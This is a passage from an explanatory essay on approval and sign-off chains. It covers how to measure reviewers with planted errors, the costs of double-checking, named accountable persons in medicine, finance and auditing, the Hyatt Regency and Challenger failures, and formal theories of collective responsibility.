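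*Time spent* is easy to collect and can expose the worst cases, such as a 300-page file approved in four minutes. A long time proves much less, because the students in the robot experiment spent as long on each board and uncovered as much of it but found fewer defects. Forcing people to slow down may not help either. Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who had to wait before answering still missed rare targets.

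Refusal rates are hard to interpret alone. A signer who has approved 200 releases in a row may not be reading them, or may work with excellent engineers. Refusals are also too rare to distinguish one signer from another, so a company should also count corrections and questions, and compare them with the faults found after release.

When two signers examine the same material without seeing each other's findings, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many defects both missed. Suppose the engineer reports 12 defects, the reviewer reports 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The engineer found 8 of the reviewer's 10, which suggests that she catches about 80% of defects. If so, her 12 are 80% of a total of 15. Together they found 14, so about one is still in the release. This estimate of missed defects is too low if some defects are obvious to everyone and others are obscure,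 because the obvious ones inflate the overlap. It is worthless if the signers have compared notes, so the company has to keep the original lists.

*Planted errors* are the most direct test, since the company knows the right answer. Airports have used them for years through a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards that the item was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Under European rules, many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

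Planting targets may also improve the search itself. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, when only 10% of the displays contained a T. When the experimenters mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the ordinary Ts without more false alarms. In a version that tracked eye movements and had two possible targets, detection rose from 68% to 76%. Further tests suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common as well as from the feedback. That benefit matters most for the last signer in a good chain, who hardly ever sees a genuine defect.

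However, when students searched for both Ts and Os but the planted targets were all Ts, they got better only at finding Ts. Eye-tracking suggested that they looked first at items resembling the planted ones rather than searching more thoroughly. A company that plants only coding errors may therefore train its signers to look for coding errors. It needs to vary what it plants, and should not treat a high score as evidence that signers would catch a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

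Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images showing the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those showing it inside a bag. Screeners who learn to recognise the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. In a release file, the equivalent would be a false test result in the wrong format. The best errors to plant are probably real defects from earlier releases that somebody caught late.

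Few chains handle enough files to measure a signer precisely. If a signer catches 16 of 20 planted defects, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 56% and 94%. Sharing the work might cut each signer's detection rate from 80% to 55%, at which point two signers together catch no more than one working alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, a company would need about 54 planted defects in files with one signer and another 54 in files with two. An airport collects that many in days, but a company with ten major releases a year would have to pool results across signers or have them review old files as an exercise. Signers will know it is an exercise, so the results will reflect their ability more than their usual performance.

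Even a few planted defects also make it possible to tell signers how well they did individually, which the Berlin remedy depends on. In ordinary work nobody knows which defects a signer overlooked, but planted defects can be checked against a list. The company has to tell signers in advance that it plants defects, and someone outside the chain should keep the list.

### The price in time

The main drawback of a second check is the time it takes. In the Sydney study, the checking nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each double check, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Across the hospital, that was about 133 nurse-hours a day and A$2.7 million a year, excluding time spent finding a colleague. Westbrook's 2026 article puts the burden at about 300 hours and $4.5 million for a children's hospital with more than 3,000 doses a day. In the simulation trial, independent double-checking added about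 five minutes to each set of medicines. At the American intensive care unit, a double check took 9.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for a single check.

Whether that time is well spent depends on what counts as an error. If the whole difference in the optional group was due to double-checking, 100 checks prevented 8 errors, and preventing each one took about 80 minutes of a colleague's time. In the older study the difference was 0.86 errors per 1,000 doses, so at the Sydney rate of 107 hours per 1,000, preventing one would take about 124 hours. The two studies evidently counted very different things, since one found hundreds of times as many errors as the other. A company considering a second signature should likewise first decide which defects it wants the second signer to catch.

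Double-checking also takes the checker away from other work. Nurses interrupt one another to get a second signature, and patients wait longer for pain relief or antibiotics. But double-checking may serve a purpose that error counts do not measure. Fylan and colleagues note that hospitals use it to stop staff diverting opioids and other controlled drugs. If a company requires a second signature to prevent fraud, evidence that it catches few honest mistakes is no reason to remove it.

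The hospital figures do not carry over directly to rare and dangerous decisions. A hospital that gives about 1,800 doses a day can hardly spare a second nurse to check each one fully and independently, and the Sydney nurses very rarely did such a check. A company with ten major releases a year could pay for two reviewers, working separately, to spend a week each on every release, or 20 working weeks in total. It could not do that for every routine update, and if it required the same signatures on all of them, its reviewers would soon be under the same pressure as the nurses.

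## Naming the person who answers for the decision

Even when a company divides the checking well, each signer can still say after an accident that the fault was in someone else's part of the file. Organizations in several high-consequence fields therefore designate a *named accountable person* in advance to answer for the decision. This may also improve the checking, since that person cannot assume the job is a colleague's.

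Arrangements for naming a responsible person differ widely, as three current rules show. Under EU law, a "Qualified Person" must certify every batch of medicine before sale. Britain's Senior Managers regime makes individual executives answerable for parts of a bank or other financial firm. British company law requires the engagement partner, who leads a company's audit, to sign the report in their own name.

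| | Qualified Person | Senior manager | Engagement partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she answers for | One batch's compliance with manufacturing standards and the product's licence | Running a defined part of the firm | An opinion on whether a company's accounts are true and fair |
| Use of other people's work | May delegate most checks, but needs continuing assurance that her reliance is justified | May delegate to suitable people, but must oversee them | May use a team and other auditors, but keeps responsibility for the opinion |
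| Possible sanctions | Vary by country and can include suspension | Fine, public censure or ban | Fine or exclusion from the profession |

### Certifying a batch of medicine

A Qualified Person certifies that every manufacturing stage complied with EU standards and, for medicines sold in the EU, with the product's marketing authorisation. This is narrower than certifying that the medicine is safe. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), which sets out how certification works, leaves ultimate responsibility for a medicine's safety, quality and efficacy with the company that holds the authorisation.

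She must personally ensure only three things: that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that it meets any extra national requirements, and that a register records it. She is also responsible for 21 other points, such as test results, supplier audits and complete records, but she may delegate the work on all of them. Under the guidance, she may rely on the company's quality system but should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded." Reading a summary can therefore be enough if she has good grounds for trusting whoever wrote it.

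When a batch passes through several factories, more than one Qualified Person may share responsibility for it. They must all agree in writing who is responsible for what, including who judges the effect of any departure from the approved process. Each takes responsibility for the stages they confirm.

Naming one person may let everyone else relax. In an experiment by Forsyth and colleagues, students took less responsibility for a result when they saw someone else as the leader. Requiring a factory's Qualified Person to sign for the work done there partly addresses this problem, because she cannot then treat the batch as entirely the final certifier's responsibility. Laboratory staff who sign nothing under this rule could still think that way.

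The Qualified Person also has a veto. An uncertified batch has to stay at the factory or in quarantine, behind physical or electronic barriers that keep it out of saleable stock. She may still certify a batch in which something unexpected happened if the product meets its registered specifications and a thorough investigation has shown that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. Without that option, a cautious person might reject good batches to protect herself, and patients might go without the medicine.

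The sanctions are less clear than the duties. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires countries to enforce the duties through administrative measures or a professional code, and lets them suspend a Qualified Person once disciplinary proceedings begin. According to *New Code of Conduct for QPs developed by EQPA*, the European QP Association wrote its own code because it knew of no official one. In Germany, pharmacists, doctors and vets who work as Qualified Persons are subject to their own professions' rules, but the ECA Foundation's *EQPA Code of Practice for QPs* (2024) lists no equivalent for people from other backgrounds, such as chemists. Two people who made the same mistake could therefore face different consequences.

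A new EU medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), but many of its provisions will apply only 24 months later (Sidley, *EU Pharma Package*, 2026). The compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026) keeps the Qualified Person and extends the role to networks of small production sites, where the Qualified Person at the central site also answers for the other sites. The manufacturer must give her resources in proportion to the number of sites and how much they do. Without that condition, a company could keep adding sites to one person's responsibilities until her certification meant very little.

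### Answering for part of a financial firm

The Senior Managers regime arose from the 2008 banking crisis, after which British regulators struggled to establish which executives had been responsible for what. It has applied to banks since 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. Goodwin Procter's *FCA revisions to the SMCR regime* (2026) gives directors and partners as examples of the people the regime covers.

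A firm needs a regulator's approval to appoint someone to one of these roles, and must file a statement describing what she will manage. The regime therefore makes her answerable for an area of the business, including decisions she did not sign. If the company with the three-person chain were a bank, the executive would answer for every release in her product line, including minor ones she never saw.

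A senior manager is not automatically to blame when something goes wrong. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for managing the activity where the breach occurred, and that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. An earlier version of this test would have made senior managers prove they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped it in 2016.

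A case at the bank TSB shows what "reasonable steps" can mean for someone relying on another party's word. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access to their money. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB had enough assurance that its main IT supplier was ready for the move. TSB was also held responsible and had already been ordered to pay £48.65 million.

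Such penalties are rare. The other prominent fine in the regime's first seven years was £642,430 for Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. The rarity could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators find cases hard to prove. An executive who sees almost nobody punished may eventually take the threat less seriously.

The PRA's own evaluation, published in 2020, was favourable, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. But firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator that answer, and the survey could not show how the same managers would have behaved without the regime. A better evaluation would examine whether named managers ask for more evidence before approving a proposal, and whether they delay or reject more proposals that later turn out to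 be unsafe.

The government and the two financial regulators consulted on changes to the regime in July 2025. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out the government's final package, and the regulators published their own rules on 22 April 2026. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists simpler criminal record checks, references and statements of responsibilities among the changes. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that most of the changes took effect on 24 April, with others following in July and September.

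The change most relevant to a sign-off chain concerns temporary cover. A firm could previously let someone without regulatory approval fill in for an absent senior manager for up to 12 weeks. Under the regulators' proposal, the firm only has to *apply* for approval within those 12 weeks, and the substitute can stay until the regulator decides. CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026) says the regulators are going ahead largely as proposed. The change avoids a gap in management, but someone the regulator has not yet vetted may approve important decisions for several months.

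A second phase will require changes to the 2000 Act. The government wants to cut the time limit for deciding applications from three months to two, though the FCA (2026) says it already decides 94.7% of them within two months. The reforms mostly reduce paperwork and keep the duty to take reasonable steps.

### Whether signing changes an audit

Company audits offer the best chance to test whether naming a person works, because countries began requiring it at different times and researchers can compare the accounts before and after. British audit reports used to carry only the firm's name. For financial years starting in or after April 2008, the partner who led the audit must sign in their own name on behalf of the firm.

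The signature does not expose the audit partner to any civil claim she would not otherwise face, but professional discipline can be severe. In 2023, the Financial Reporting Council fined Peter Meehan £350,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years over KPMG's audits of Carillion, a construction company that had collapsed.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British audits before and after the signature requirement. Afterwards, companies had smaller *abnormal accruals*, the part of reported profit that neither cash flows nor normal business activity explains. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating the figures. Companies also became less likely to only narrowly meet an earnings target, auditors qualified their opinions more often, and reported earnings became more informative to investors.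 The results were generally similar when they compared the British companies with American and other European ones.

Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* reproduces part of their reasoning. A more accountable partner may do more work and have her team do more. Audit fees rose significantly after the change, which fits that explanation, but a partner who felt more exposed might also charge more for the same work. A rise in qualified opinions does not necessarily mean better judgment either, because someone who expects personal blame may add a reservation that the evidence does not justify.

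Results from other countries are less encouraging. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared the Netherlands, which had no tradition of partners signing, with the United Kingdom and found no evidence that the Dutch requirement had changed audit quality. The United States has required audit firms to disclose the partner's name since 2017. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) used several comparison groups and found little evidence that this had improved audits or changed fees.

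The American rule on naming audit partners is weaker than the British one. The firm discloses the partner's name on a separate form, which it can file weeks after the report, and she does not sign the report itself. Signing an opinion in her own name may feel like more of a personal commitment than being listed in a regulator's database.

American partners also had a good deal to lose before disclosure. Their firms and the companies they audited knew who they were, inspectors reviewed samples of their work, and investors could sue the firm. Disclosure added a public audience to the existing ones. The same explanation could apply in the Netherlands if Dutch partners were already careful, but that would make the improvement among British partners harder to explain.

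Timing may explain part of the British result. The signature rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors everywhere had reasons to be more sceptical. Comparing British companies with foreign ones controls for changes that affected all of them, but not for other changes that happened only in Britain. Abnormal accruals are also an indirect measure of what an auditor did. Together, the studies give the designer of an approval chain some reason to think that a personal signature can help where individuals were previously anonymous, but little reason to expect much from publishing the names of people who are already accountable to someone.

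Publishing names also lets outsiders look for patterns in individuals' decisions. Australia has required this for audit partners since the 1970s, and CPA Practice Advisor describes a study there of partners who earned a large share of their fees from a network of linked clients. The chance that the auditor openly doubted a company's survival was about 3.3% with that degree of dependence, compared with 7.3% without it. Outsiders could find that pattern only because they knew which partner had led each audit. A company could look for patterns among its own signers by keeping records that link each approval to a person and its outcome.

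### What the engineer's seal covered at the Hyatt Regency

Two walkways hung above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, one directly over the other. On 17 July 1981, both fell into the crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) explains how the steel connection that failed got through several checks.

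Daniel Duncan ran the structural design. Jack Gillum, the president of their engineering firm, was the named engineer and put his professional seal on the drawings. A separate company, Havens Steel, fabricated the parts. Engineers could design a connection themselves or leave it to the fabricator, and they showed which by how they drew it. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design these connections. But his drawings made them look finished and left out the loads Havens would have needed, so Havens assumed he had designed them.

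In the original design, each rod ran from the ceiling through both walkways, so the connections on the upper walkway had to support only that walkway. Havens then proposed hanging the upper walkway from the ceiling and the lower one from the upper, which meant the connections on the upper walkway had to hold up both. Duncan approved the change without doing the necessary calculations. The original connections had only 60% of the strength that the building code required, and the ones in the finished hotel had 31%.

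The engineers had two more chances to find the problem. The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of such connections when Havens sent back its drawings. A technician asked Duncan about the switch from one set of rods to two, but Duncan replied that it was basically the same, and nobody checked the connection. The second chance came when the atrium roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid the firm to review the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to "personally look at every connection in the hotel," but the firm checked only the roof steel, then reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

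Under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed any plans for a project was responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had not attached one, so the court held him responsible even for drawings that Havens produced after Gillum had applied his seal. His duty was *non-delegable*, meaning that he remained responsible for work he passed on to others, whether or not engineers customarily left such connections to fabricators.

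The court upheld the decision to revoke both men's licences and the firm's certificate. Gillum was answerable for Duncan's failures and also for his own, because he had sealed a crucial drawing without reviewing it or making sure that somebody else had. Duncan's revocation shows that the rule did not protect people working under the named engineer, so a subordinate has no reason to relax because somebody else's seal is on the drawing.

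Gillum argued that he had no authority over Havens's employees and so could not accept responsibility for what they drew. The principle is reasonable, but it did not help him much because his firm had to approve the fabricator's drawings and could have rejected them, and he could have disclaimed them. Missouri Revised Statutes' *§ 327.411. Personal seal, how used* still allows an engineer to disclaim parts of a project. That is safe only if somebody checks that another qualified person has accepted each excluded part. Otherwise, a written disclaimer can leave the same gap in responsibility that Duncan and Havens left by accident.

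Gillum's seal meant that an engineer could be held responsible for the connection without anyone first proving which company should have designed it. The American Society of Civil Engineers was still divided over how much blame he deserved. Its ethics committee wanted to expel him, according to ASCE (2007), but its board thought he was "vicariously responsible", not grossly negligent, and suspended him for three years. The investigation was also complex, and the state commission that examined the case held 27 days of hearings and wrote 442 pages.

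### Who signed and who refused before Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters because its rubber seals, called O-rings, failed. NASA had an elaborate sign-off chain, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that officials had followed its steps. The information that should have stopped the launch did not reach the officials higher in the chain.

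The process had four levels. Contractors at Level IV certified in writing that their parts were ready. NASA's project managers reviewed the certifications at Level III, the shuttle programme manager at Level II, and the head of space flight at Level I. Joseph Kilminster signed the certification for Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, on 9 January. Six days later, he and Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, signed an endorsement that, like the certification, did not mention the O-rings.

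Both men had reason to know about the problem. NASA had classified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and damage on an earlier flight had led to a formal restriction on launches. Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Arnold Aldrich at Level II and Jesse Moore at Level I did not know about the restriction. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the Commission found no mention of the restriction in several inches of readiness paperwork.

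On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers met to discuss a forecast of temperatures far below any they had experience with. In a teleconference that evening, they recommended against launching below 53°F. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break, one senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation, although their engineers still objected.

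NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so Kilminster signed it at the company's plant in Utah and faxed it. McDonald's refusal did not stop the launch because anyone with authority to sign for Thiokol could take his place. If the rule had required the agreement of one named Thiokol engineer, with no substitute allowed, that engineer's refusal would have forced NASA to postpone the launch or openly override the refusal.

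Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects at Mulloy's centre, then decided not to tell Level II about the dispute. Moore and Aldrich decided to launch without knowing that the contractor had first advised against it, that its engineers still opposed it, or that somebody had refused to sign. They also did not clearly understand another contractor's concern about ice on the launch pad. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

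Naming the official at the top would have made little difference to this, since Moore already had the authority to stop the launch but lacked the information. Mulloy's certificate had no section for objections. An approval chain can reduce this danger by requiring every certificate to list open objections, earlier recommendations and waived restrictions, and by letting anyone who refuses to sign send their reasons directly to the final signer. Someone who leaves the objections section empty is then at least claiming that there were none, and may later have to defend that claim.

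### Which kind of accountability improves judgment

Having to answer to someone can make people think harder or merely defend themselves better. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of the experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concludes that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, concerned with how people reached their judgment, and entitled to ask for a justification.

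Each condition matters because it removes an easier way to satisfy the audience. Someone who knows what her boss wants can simply agree with him. This fits what happened at Thiokol, where the managers knew their customer was unhappy with the advice to delay. Someone who has already committed herself tends to look for reasons why she was right, so a signer who first hears about a review after approving a release will probably put her effort into defending the decision instead of making a better one.

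Under *process accountability*, people have to justify how they reached a judgment, whatever its result. Under *outcome accountability*, they are rewarded or blamed for the result alone. In an experiment by Simonson and Staw that Lerner and Tetlock discuss, participants decided whether to put more money into a product that was doing badly. Those who expected to justify their method were less inclined to add money than those who expected to be judged on the results. A person who will be blamed for a failure may keep going in the hope that it turns into a success.

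Later research gives a more mixed picture of process accountability. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Accountable forecasters did better than the rest, and those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, by a margin that grew over time. But process accountability made people better at sharing useful knowledge, and combining the two kinds kept some of the advantages of each.

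Forecasters in that tournament made many predictions and soon found out whether they were right. Outcomes are much less informative for someone who signs a few major decisions a year. Suppose a signer approves ten releases a year. If she is careful, 1% of her approvals lead to an accident, and if she is careless, 3% do. Over five years, about 39% of careful signers would have at least one accident, while 22% of careless ones would have none. A company that judged its signers by accidents alone would punish many careful people.

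Outcome accountability also encourages defensive refusals, because people notice an accident but rarely notice the benefit lost when somebody blocks a safe release. If a release would do £1 million of good and an accident would cause £20 million of harm, the release is worth approving when the chance of an accident is below 5%. But if the signer expects an accident to hurt her 200 times as much as a successful release helps her, she will refuse whenever the chance is above 0.5%. She would block every release with a risk between 0.5% and 5%, all of which are worth approving on average.

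A company can reduce this by reviewing refusals as well as approvals, and asking in both cases whether the evidence at the time supported the decision. It may still want signers to lean towards refusing a very dangerous product, but it should then set the stricter threshold openly rather than let it depend on how frightened each signer is.

The named-person rules are mainly about process. The Missouri court said the engineers' conduct would have justified discipline even if the walkways had never fallen, and British senior managers answer for whether they took reasonable steps. But most investigations start after an accident or scandal. The Missouri licensing board filed its complaint against Gillum and Duncan only after the collapse had killed 114 people. A signer who knows this may reasonably think that she answers for outcomes, despite the rule's wording.

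The company could correct that with routine inspection, choosing some approved and refused files at random each year and asking the signers to explain them to an expert from outside the product team. Signers would know about the reviews in advance, but not which files would be chosen or what the expert thought of them. This would meet most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions and provide the individual feedback that reduced loafing in the Berlin inspection experiments. If there are enough files, the company can also plant defects in some of them and score signers on catching them, which is a fairer measure of outcomes than accidents are.

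The person also has to be accountable for the right thing. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people used an automated aid that sometimes gave bad advice. They made fewer mistakes from trusting it when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A company that holds a reviewer accountable for meeting the release date should not expect careful reviews, though it may well get approvals on time.

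### Blame without control

The most serious objection to naming people is that a company may name somebody who could not have prevented the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone* in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system they only partly controlled fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

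One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they did not understand. They made serious mistakes, but she argues that attention to those mistakes obscured how the automation had left them poorly prepared to take over. Her argument is about how blame is divided between the nearest human and the people who designed the system, so it applies even when the operator is partly at fault.

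A sign-off chain can do the same without automation. If a company gives its reviewer a 300-page file on the afternoon before a release, hides the engineers' disagreements and expects him to sign, naming him mainly protects whoever set the deadline. The main benefit of making him accountable is that he checks more carefully, and he may not be able to. Gillum had more control, because he could have ordered the calculations, rejected the fabricator's drawings or withheld his seal.

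Scapegoating is easiest when the named person is junior. The Senior Managers regime is meant to prevent it by naming people who control budgets and staff, but they may be too far from the work to judge it. Under the medicines rule, the named person is a specialist who understands the product, and the company remains responsible for it too. For the three-person release, the company could make the safety reviewer answerable for the technical judgment and the executive answerable for giving him enough time, staff and access to the evidence. If the executive refused his request for another week and he missed a defect as a result, the record would show that she had made that decision.

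A right to refuse does little good if the company can quietly remove the person who uses it. The Council of the European Union's text for the new medicines law requires a manufacturer to give its Qualified Person the resources and access she needs, and to tell the authorities immediately if it unexpectedly replaces her. Notification makes it harder to bring in a more compliant signer unnoticed, though it does not guarantee that she will keep her job.

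McDonald had no such protection at Thiokol. After he told investigators about the engineers' objections, the company took away much of his responsibility and restored it only under pressure from Congress. By then the investigation had made him famous. An engineer who prevents an accident by refusing to sign will usually have no disaster to prove her right, so the company has to protect her before anyone can know whether she was right.

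## Assigning responsibility after a failed approval

Naming one person in advance settles who must answer for a decision, but not how much blame the other signers deserve if it goes wrong. Suppose the engineer, the reviewer and the executive all approved a release, and a defect in it injured several customers. An investigator has to decide whether to blame one of the signers, all of them, the company or nobody.

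### Blaming the top, or blaming everyone

The quickest answers are to blame the most senior person or the whole group. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) argues that both distort the idea of responsibility. According to *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014), leaders who publicly "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, at least in politics, and the search for anyone else responsible often stops there. Blaming by rank can also be unfair, because an executive may have had no way of knowing about a defect that an engineer hid. Blaming the whole group assigns the same blame to a signer who falsified a test log and the colleague she deceived.

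Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described four models in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998):

- *Corporate:* the organisation answers as if it were a person.
- *Hierarchical:* whoever is at the top answers for everyone below.
- *Collective:* every member answers for what the organisation did.
- *Individual:* each person answers for their own contribution.

Bovens prefers the individual model, provided the organisation gives people enough freedom and protection to act responsibly. Allan McDonald's treatment after the *Challenger* accident shows why that condition matters. Thompson also defends individual responsibility, and most of his work on the subject concerns what it requires and which excuses are valid.

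### What a signer must have done to deserve blame

Besides the causal test, Thompson uses a volitional test of whether a person could have acted otherwise. The causal test only sets a threshold for responsibility, but the volitional test can also affect how much blame the person deserves. Pleas of ignorance and compulsion fall under the volitional test.

He is sceptical of officials who say "I had no choice." They usually mean that they did not choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. An executive whose contract required a release by Friday may have had only bad options, but she still picked one. She may also have been able to pay for extra testing before the deadline. The investigator should therefore work out what she could realistically have done.

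Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Even if nobody can be said to have caused "the injuries", somebody decided to skip the cold-weather test.

Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues list five conditions for blaming an individual. Any of these conditions can fail for all three signers at once.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The signer can understand reasons and act on them | The company has replaced all three signers with automated checks |
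| Causation | Her act or omission contributed to the harm | Two signatures were enough and all three people signed, so no single signature made a difference |
| Knowledge | She knew of the danger or should have known | Each signer knew one fact, and only the combination was alarming |
| Freedom | Nobody compelled her | A government ordered the release and threatened all three with prison |
| Wrongdoing | She broke a rule or duty | Everyone followed a reasonable procedure with a flaw that nobody had noticed |

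The knowledge condition is probably the most likely to fail in a company that divides its work. Suppose the engineer knows that a sensor is unreliable in the cold, the reviewer knows that the emergency shutdown depends on that sensor, and the executive knows that the product will go on sale in Norway. If nobody had the job of putting these facts together, all three may have a fair excuse. The conditions can also fail in different ways for different people, so the investigator cannot assume that one excuse covers everyone.

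### Which signatures caused the release

Whether a signature counts as a cause of the approval depends on the test. Under the usual "but for" test, none of the three signatures was a cause, because any two were enough to approve the release. Under the *NESS test* from law, a signature is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. The engineer's and the reviewer's signatures were enough together, but neither was enough alone, so both were causes. The third signature was also a cause, because it formed a sufficient pair with either of the others.

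Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use the NESS test and add that, to be responsible, a person must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome. Each of the three signers had one, because she could have refused. On this account, all three are responsible even though none could have changed the result alone.

Under a stricter definition in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), a person is responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, she could have guaranteed a different one whatever the others did. This test depends only on what she had the power to do, not on how carefully she checked or how responsible she felt. The table applies all three tests to a harmful release. Where people vote in sequence, each sees the earlier votes.

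| Rule and votes | "But for" causes | NESS causes | Could have guaranteed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must approve, and all do | All three | All three | All three |
| Two of three, voting at once: all approve | Nobody | All three | Nobody |
| Two of three, voting at once: engineer and reviewer approve | Engineer and reviewer | Engineer and reviewer | Nobody |
| Two of three, in sequence: engineer approves, reviewer refuses, executive approves | Engineer and executive | Engineer and executive | Executive |
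| Two of three, in sequence: engineer refuses, reviewer and executive approve | Reviewer and executive | Reviewer and executive | Reviewer and executive |

When every signer must approve, the tests agree, so no signer can escape blame by arguing about causation. Under majority rule, the choice of test matters. In the third row, a no vote from the engineer would have blocked the release if the others had voted as they did. But she could not have *guaranteed* that result, because the executive might have voted yes.

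Majority voting can therefore protect voters from responsibility in Naumov and Tao's sense. In one of their examples, a dean who wants to avoid making an unpopular decision passes it to three academics, who vote by secret ballot. No single academic could have guaranteed either result, but the dean could have, so the dean remains responsible. People may assign blame differently, since participants in the delegation experiment mostly punished whoever made the final choice.

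### What it costs to have exactly one person responsible

Naumov and Tao use *responsibility gap* to mean a responsibility void, an outcome for which nobody is responsible. Naumov and his co-authors use *diffusion* to mean that two or more people are responsible for the same outcome, not the weakened feeling of responsibility that psychologists study.

Their example of a decision with several vetoes is the launch of American Minuteman missiles. The president must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. All three are responsible for a launch, because any of them could have prevented it. But if a launch should have happened and didn't, nobody is responsible, since none of them could have guaranteed it alone.

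A sign-off chain has the same structure. Three people are responsible for a harmful approval, but usually no one is responsible for a mistaken refusal. The exception is when the last signer refuses after seeing everyone else approve. She is responsible because her signature would have guaranteed approval.

Naumov and Tao prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone can see the earlier steps avoids responsibility gaps for both outcomes only if it is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that however the decision unfolds, someone at some point can settle it either way alone. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that avoiding diffusion requires the same thing when people act in turn. With only two people, one of them must have that power from the start.

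Responsibility can be diffused even in an elected dictatorship, where one elected body can always get its way. The US Congress is such a body in this model because it can override the president's veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress then lets it die, both are responsible, because either could have made it law.

The company would have to give up its separate vetoes to ensure that exactly one person is responsible whatever happens. It could let the executive decide and have the engineer and the reviewer only advise. Everyone would know whom to blame, but a careless executive could release a dangerous product even if both advisers objected.

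A company might care only about who is responsible for harmful releases and accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for a mistaken refusal. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) examines procedures with one bad outcome and finds many nontrivial ones that avoid both gaps and diffusion of responsibility. In the paper's example, a dance team is disqualified unless a woman and a man wear the same colour. If Ann chooses after Bob and Charles, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a disqualification. If she chooses first, both men are responsible, because either could have matched her.

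Changing the order of approvals cannot remove diffusion of responsibility from a chain in which everyone must approve. Jiang and Naumov point out that if two people acting at the same time could each have prevented the harm, each still can when they act in turn. Diffusion in this sense follows from having several people who can stop a release. Naumov and his co-authors call it undesirable because it may lead to a bystander effect or a "circle of blame", but their proofs do not test whether it does, which depends on the conditions that encourage or discourage loafing.

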